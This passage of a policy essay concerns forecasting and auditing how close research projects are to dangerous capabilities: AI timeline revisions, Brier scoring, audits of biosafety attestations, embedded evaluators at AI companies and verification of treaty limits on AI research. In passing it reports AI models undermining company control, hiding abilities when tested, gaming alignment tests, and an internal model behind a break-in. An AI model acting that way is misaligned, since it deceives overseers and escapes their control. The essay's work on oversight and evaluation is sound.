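Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but did not expect a score of 97 per cent until 2030. By the end of 2025, models had reached 40 per cent, already above the forecast for 2026. On the last item in the table, Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of success by December 2027.

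Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done well by expecting whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. This is awkward for reviewers, who would normally discount these executives' forecasts because they have products to sell. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

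Todd gives two reasons for the errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's estimates fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had not fully appreciated that early progress on a test tends to multiply the score, so going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, adding two points a year gives 12 per cent after four more years, but doubling each year gives 64. A developer who sets an alert level by drawing a straight line through low scores could make the same mistake.

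### Three revisions in one year

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. More data later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

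Then their forecasts started to look too slow. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the forecasters' dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

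That confidence lasted less than three months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at only 50 per cent. They changed their minds mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving AI at about twice the historical rate, mostly thanks to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that by November at less than 4 per cent.

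Nobody can score the November forecast yet, and it depends heavily on one estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. These forecasters work on the question full time, publish their models and check their own record, yet they still revised their dates by a year or more within a few months. A committee that rates a few AI proposals each quarter is unlikely to do better.

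Moving every date earlier would be a crude remedy, because some forecasts were already too early. The 2025 scenario was too fast, and the engineers who thought the technology for Lance was ready were wrong in the same direction. Timing errors also affect many ratings at once. If a whole field speeds up, every project in it is closer to a dangerous capability than its reviewers thought, so averaging their ratings does not cancel the error.

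### How a rating in years goes stale

If a reviewer places an AI project eight years from a dangerous capability, they have in effect estimated that eight years of work remain at today's pace. If the pace grows by 50 per cent a year, the field will do (1.5ᵗ − 1) / ln 1.5 years of that work in *t* years, and will finish all eight after about 3.6 years.

| Years since the rating | Time left according to the original rating | Time left if a reviewer re-rates at the current pace | Time actually left |
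|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After two years, anyone relying on the file would think the capability was six years away, when it was really a year and a half away. A new rating helps a lot, but it is still too long at first because the reviewer assumes the current pace will continue. The growth rate is invented, and a slowdown would make the original rating too short instead.

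The rating would stay useful for longer if the reviewer recorded the remaining work separately from the assumed pace. If AI progress then sped up, a colleague could change the pace without judging the whole project again. The adjustment would differ from step to step. AI might cut protein design from months to hours, but cells would still take days to grow.

### A study that would test the ratings

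To find out how accurate the ratings are, funders would have to collect them as forecasts that can be scored against outcomes, rather than as vague grades. Before a project starts, each reviewer would write down an outcome, a date and a probability. For example, a reviewer might give a 10 per cent chance that another team will use the project's results to make a mirror ribosome by the end of 2031.

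An outside body would keep the ratings sealed until the date arrived, and the people who judged the outcomes would not see them, so hindsight would affect neither the ratings nor the judgments. In ordinary records, if a funder adds safeguards because a reviewer rated a project as near, and nothing bad happens, the rating looks like a false alarm even if it was right. To avoid this, the study should use extra ratings that have no influence on the funder's decision. The one exception would be when a sealed rating gave a severe outcome more than some agreed probability. The outside body would then warn the funder, and the analysts would treat that project separately.

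The organisers would also have to define the outcomes in advance. "Contributed to a bioweapon" is a bad choice because it will almost never happen, and people could argue about it for years if it did. It is more practical to use component outcomes, such as an altered virus growing more than ten times as well as its parent, or an AI model reaching a set score on a named test. The project, or other people's normal work, should reveal these outcomes anyway, so that nobody runs a dangerous experiment just to check a forecast. The study should also include projects that were refused funding, because another laboratory may do the same work with money from elsewhere.

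The choice of follow-up dates could easily decide the result, as the look-back period did for Hindsight. If the study stopped after five years, most basic biology would look correctly rated as distant. Checks at 2, 5, 10 and 20 years would be more informative for biology, while AI projects would need a first check after about six months.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities. Each forecast scores (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the reviewer gave and *o* is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. Todd's 7 per cent for the mathematics problem scores (0.07 − 1)² = 0.865, which is very poor, though a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

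Here are two invented reviewers who rated the same five projects:

| Project | Did the outcome happen? | Reviewer A | Squared error | Reviewer B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.05 | 0.9025 |
| 2 | No | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | No | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | No | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | No | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
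| Brier score | | | 0.062 | | 0.183 |

Reviewer B rated every project as distant. That was nearly right for four projects out of five, but missing the one hazard gave B a poor score. Someone who knew only that one project in five has the outcome, and answered 20 per cent every time, would have scored 0.16. B did worse than that, so B's ratings added nothing. A study should always include this comparison, because a Brier score means little without it.

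The Brier score becomes misleading when hazards are very rare. Among 1,000 projects with five hazards, a reviewer who answers zero every time gets a near-perfect 0.005. Another reviewer gives 50 per cent to all five hazards and to 20 harmless projects, and zero to the rest. That reviewer gets a worse score, 0.00625, even though a committee that looked closely at those 25 projects would have caught every hazard. The score penalises the second reviewer for exaggerating the odds, and it treats a missed hazard and a false alarm of the same size as equally bad. The organisers should therefore also report missed hazards and false alarms separately.

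Choosing more common outcomes would also help. If a component outcome happened in 10 per cent of projects, 400 projects would produce about 40 cases, which is probably enough to show whether projects rated near a dangerous capability reach that outcome more often than the others. Several funders could assemble 400 projects together. They might have useful results within a year or two for AI projects, but for basic biology they should expect to wait at least the nine years that Hindsight found for directed research.

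## Audits, re-rating and the incentives of reviewers

A study like that would take years, and funders also need to catch wrong ratings in time to stop a project. Under its July 2026 policy on life-science research, the U.S. government relies mainly on investigators to catch them. Investigators must keep comparing their work with the policy's definitions and tell the funding agency if their aims, key staff or institutions change. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours.

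This is stricter than the last version of the growth condition on the EcoHealth grant, which no longer required work to stop automatically. But investigators can report a result only if they recognise what it means. There is also no deadline for reporting a result that moves a project only into the middle tier, which the national board reviews.

The institution's committee reviews a project each year only if the national board examined it before an agency funded it. Most projects will probably start with a negative attestation, the investigator's written statement that the work belongs to neither restricted group. The policy schedules no annual review for these projects, although they include any with a hazard that both the investigator and the agency missed. After funding, an audit may be the only chance for an outsider to notice such a hazard.

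### What a random audit would catch

The national board "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of negative attestations a year. There is no minimum, so it could audit none.

Suppose it audits the full 25 per cent, and its auditors recognise every wrong attestation they read. If 20 attestations are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. If only two are wrong, the chance is 0.75², or 56 per cent. A random audit will therefore usually show when a system makes many mistakes, but it will often miss a rare one. Even with 20 wrong attestations, the auditors should expect to find only five, and the other 15 projects would continue.

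Real auditors will recognise only some of the errors they review. If they recognise a share *d*, they catch each wrong attestation with probability 0.25 × *d* and miss all *n* of them with probability (1 − 0.25*d*)ⁿ.

| Share of errors the auditors recognise | Chance of missing all 20 | Expected number found out of 20 | Chance of missing both of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3% | 5 | 56% |
| Half | 7% | 2.5 | 77% |
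| One in five | 36% | 1 | 90% |

Auditors could plausibly recognise only a small share of the errors in borderline work. Only two of the eight experts who judged the iGEM insect project would have stopped it, so if those two were right, a single auditor would probably have passed it. An audit that finds one error is hard to interpret, because the best estimate of the total would be four wrong attestations if the auditors recognise every error, but 20 if they recognise one in five.

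The board could measure how often its auditors recognise errors by slipping in test attestations with known errors. It could also have two auditors read the same sample separately. Suppose the first finds six errors, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's six, so the second list probably contains about half of all the errors in the sample. The estimated total is therefore ten, of which the two auditors together found eight. This estimate will be too low if both auditors tend to miss the same kinds of error.

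Auditors will also object to some sound attestations. If 20 out of 10,000 attestations are wrong, a sample of 2,500 will contain about five of them. Auditors who recognised all five but also objected to 1 per cent of the sound ones would raise about 30 objections, of which about 25 would be false alarms. Somebody else should confirm an objection before a laboratory has to stop work.

Agencies could find more errors for the same effort by reading the riskiest attestations first. Suppose a rough screen, perhaps by a language model, puts ten of the 20 wrong attestations into a group of 1,000. Reading that whole group and a random 1,500 of the rest would find about 12 errors, compared with five from reading 2,500 chosen entirely at random. The policy allows the board only a random audit, but funding agencies already have to check the attestation on every proposal they consider funding. The random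 sample would still be worth keeping because it shows which errors the screen misses.

### What investigators and institutions stand to gain

An investigator who rates a project as distant avoids a full risk-benefit assessment, a review that may take 90 days, and possibly a refusal. If the rating is wrong, the investigator can lose current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. If auditors sample 25 per cent of attestations and recognise every error in the sample, the expected ban for a wrong attestation, assuming the maximum penalty, is 0.25 × 60 months, or 15 months. If they recognise only one error in five, the expected ban is three months, about as long as the avoided review could have taken.

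Even that assumes the maximum penalty. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy does not call the penalties automatic. Few scientists are likely to make this calculation deliberately. The incentive probably matters most in borderline cases, where an honest person can easily settle on the convenient answer.

Institutions face the opposite pressure, because an agency may treat one researcher's violation as the whole institution's. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal life-science money, so a five-year ban would cost it $1.5 billion. If a missed hazard carried a 1 per cent chance of that ban, the expected loss would be $15 million. If flagging a harmless project cost $500,000 in delay, it should flag any project with more than about a 3 per cent chance of being misclassified (0.5 / (0.5 + 15)). A university that put the chance of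 a ban at 10 per cent would flag projects above about 0.3 per cent.

The policy also makes compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A technician who knows an attestation is false therefore has a reason to come forward, and may catch more than an auditor who sees only the paperwork. But universities will also have another reason to over-report.

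One of the penalties could discourage honesty because it covers failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous results, as well as deliberate falsehood. An investigator who realises in March what a January experiment showed would have to admit missing it for two months. Agencies could reduce the temptation to keep quiet by promising leniency to anyone who promptly reports a late discovery.

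An investigator can also split a proposal, for example by submitting a project with a 6 per cent chance of a dangerous outcome as three projects with a 2 per cent chance each, which sounds more like "highly unlikely". An audit of 25 per cent of attestations would pick at least one of the three 58 per cent of the time, but all three only 1.6 per cent of the time, and each looks harmless alone. The board could instead sample investigators and read all of each investigator's proposals together. Rewording a proposal is harder to catch. A team that "characterises" variants and a team that "seeks" them might do the same experiments, but only the second has described something the policy bans outright.

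There is little evidence that any of this happens. EcoHealth told NIH that its planned viruses were "highly unlikely" to cause disease. That forecast served EcoHealth's interests, but an honest mistake would explain it equally well. In 2025 NIH's leaders insisted on a very broad list of suspect projects, but they were carrying out an order, so their behavior reveals little about a university protecting its funding. The new penalties can't have shown their effect yet, since the board and the guidance still seemed not to be in place in early December 2026. Nobody appears to have counted split or reworded proposals, and one that succeeded in avoiding review would leave little trace.

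Committee members who work for the university share its interest in keeping its grants, even if they have no stake in the project. Members of the national board have less to gain from any one project, but they are likely to err towards caution because the public would blame them for an outbreak and would rarely hear about a delayed treatment.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

AI companies have started to let outsiders watch research in progress. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

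Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

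Access like this has already produced something close to a re-rating. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. An outsider who saw only the published report would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

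Readers can't check METR's reasoning in the same way. The estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also says Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those announced in October. The two documents don't make clear whether the October terms covered the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

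A committee of the UK Parliament asked for the full version of the November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material could speed up other developers, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. That seems a reasonable compromise, since Anthropic objects to competitors reading the material.

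OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that this is not comparable to employee-like access and that OpenAI decides whether to grant more. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

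Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one of them. If Transluce found warning signs in a similar model, its unredacted report would go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not learn of them from Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six worked inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A spoken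 warning from an employee could therefore guide Apollo's work without reaching the public, although Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give assessors employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

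Better access would not solve every problem with audits. Cotra (2026) thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify or falsify. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the company's alignment tests. A biology auditor, by contrast, has a definite claim to check, the attestation, but may see little of the laboratory behind it.

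### Checking a ban on AI research

If governments restricted AI research by treaty, they would have to audit people who might be hiding their work. Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to do this in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, without deciding which research a treaty should ban. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, support compliance but don't verify it in the usual sense.

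| What inspectors are checking | What they could observe | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Tips from whistleblowers, chip rentals, hiring, seized files | A small data centre that nobody reports |
| Declared laboratories | Code, experiment records, research plans, draft papers | Work on private devices, and where a plan will eventually lead |
| Declared AI chips | Training code, power and memory use, what models read and write | Disguised work, and anything on undeclared chips |
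| New AI models | An unexplained jump in ability | Which research caused it, and abilities a model hides when it notices a test |

Early research is the hardest to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two well-known language models needed less computing power than eight leading AI chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret team would eventually want far more chips. Inspectors who reviewed the training code on large declared clusters could stop the team from using its new method there, even if they never found the team.

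Scher rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the most promising ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But if AI systems do the research, fewer people will know about a secret project and be able to report it.

Researchers at declared laboratories could register their plans in advance, much as US investigators must classify their proposals. Scher sees this mainly as a way to prevent accidental violations, but it would also mean that a laboratory that ran an unregistered project could not blame a misclassification. An easier option is to have five or more employees from different divisions sign each statement of compliance. This would not stop a competent cheat, but in biology a second member of the laboratory could similarly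 sign the attestation. Scher warns that bad actors could use the more intrusive methods for political repression, which is a good reason to start with the milder ones.

### Making ratings easier to correct

Reviewers could write down how they think harm would occur, as the iGEM researchers suggested. For the cattle-virus project, a reviewer might write that a variant could evade the vaccine, leave the laboratory on equipment and spread between herds. An auditor could then check whether such a variant had appeared and whether staff disinfected the equipment. An auditor given only a score of "3 out of 5" could check neither. If the reviewer fears deliberate misuse, the account should stay short and confidential, because details could help someone cause the harm.

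Committees that collect private ratings before discussion should also keep the individual scores. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as ratings of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, but in the first case one member sees a serious danger. Auditors could read such projects first.

A committee could anchor the grades with example projects, agreeing, for instance, that a "2" resembles one described project and a "4" another. This could have prevented some of the confusion over whether making psilocybin counted as misuse. Examples go out of date, as the COVID-19 example in the 2024 guidance shows, and applicants can word proposals to resemble the safest example. The organisers should replace the examples regularly and keep a few unpublished to test whether reviewers still give them the same grades.

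Every rating should also have an expiry date. If a project becomes dangerous at a random point in the year, reviewers will find out six months later on average if they review annually, and about six weeks later if they review quarterly. A year may be adequate for slow laboratory work, but it is too long for AI. Reviewers should also re-rate a project early if another team completes one of the missing components. The new reviewer should write down a rating before seeing the old one, since it is easy to confirm a colleague's number without thinking about the project again.
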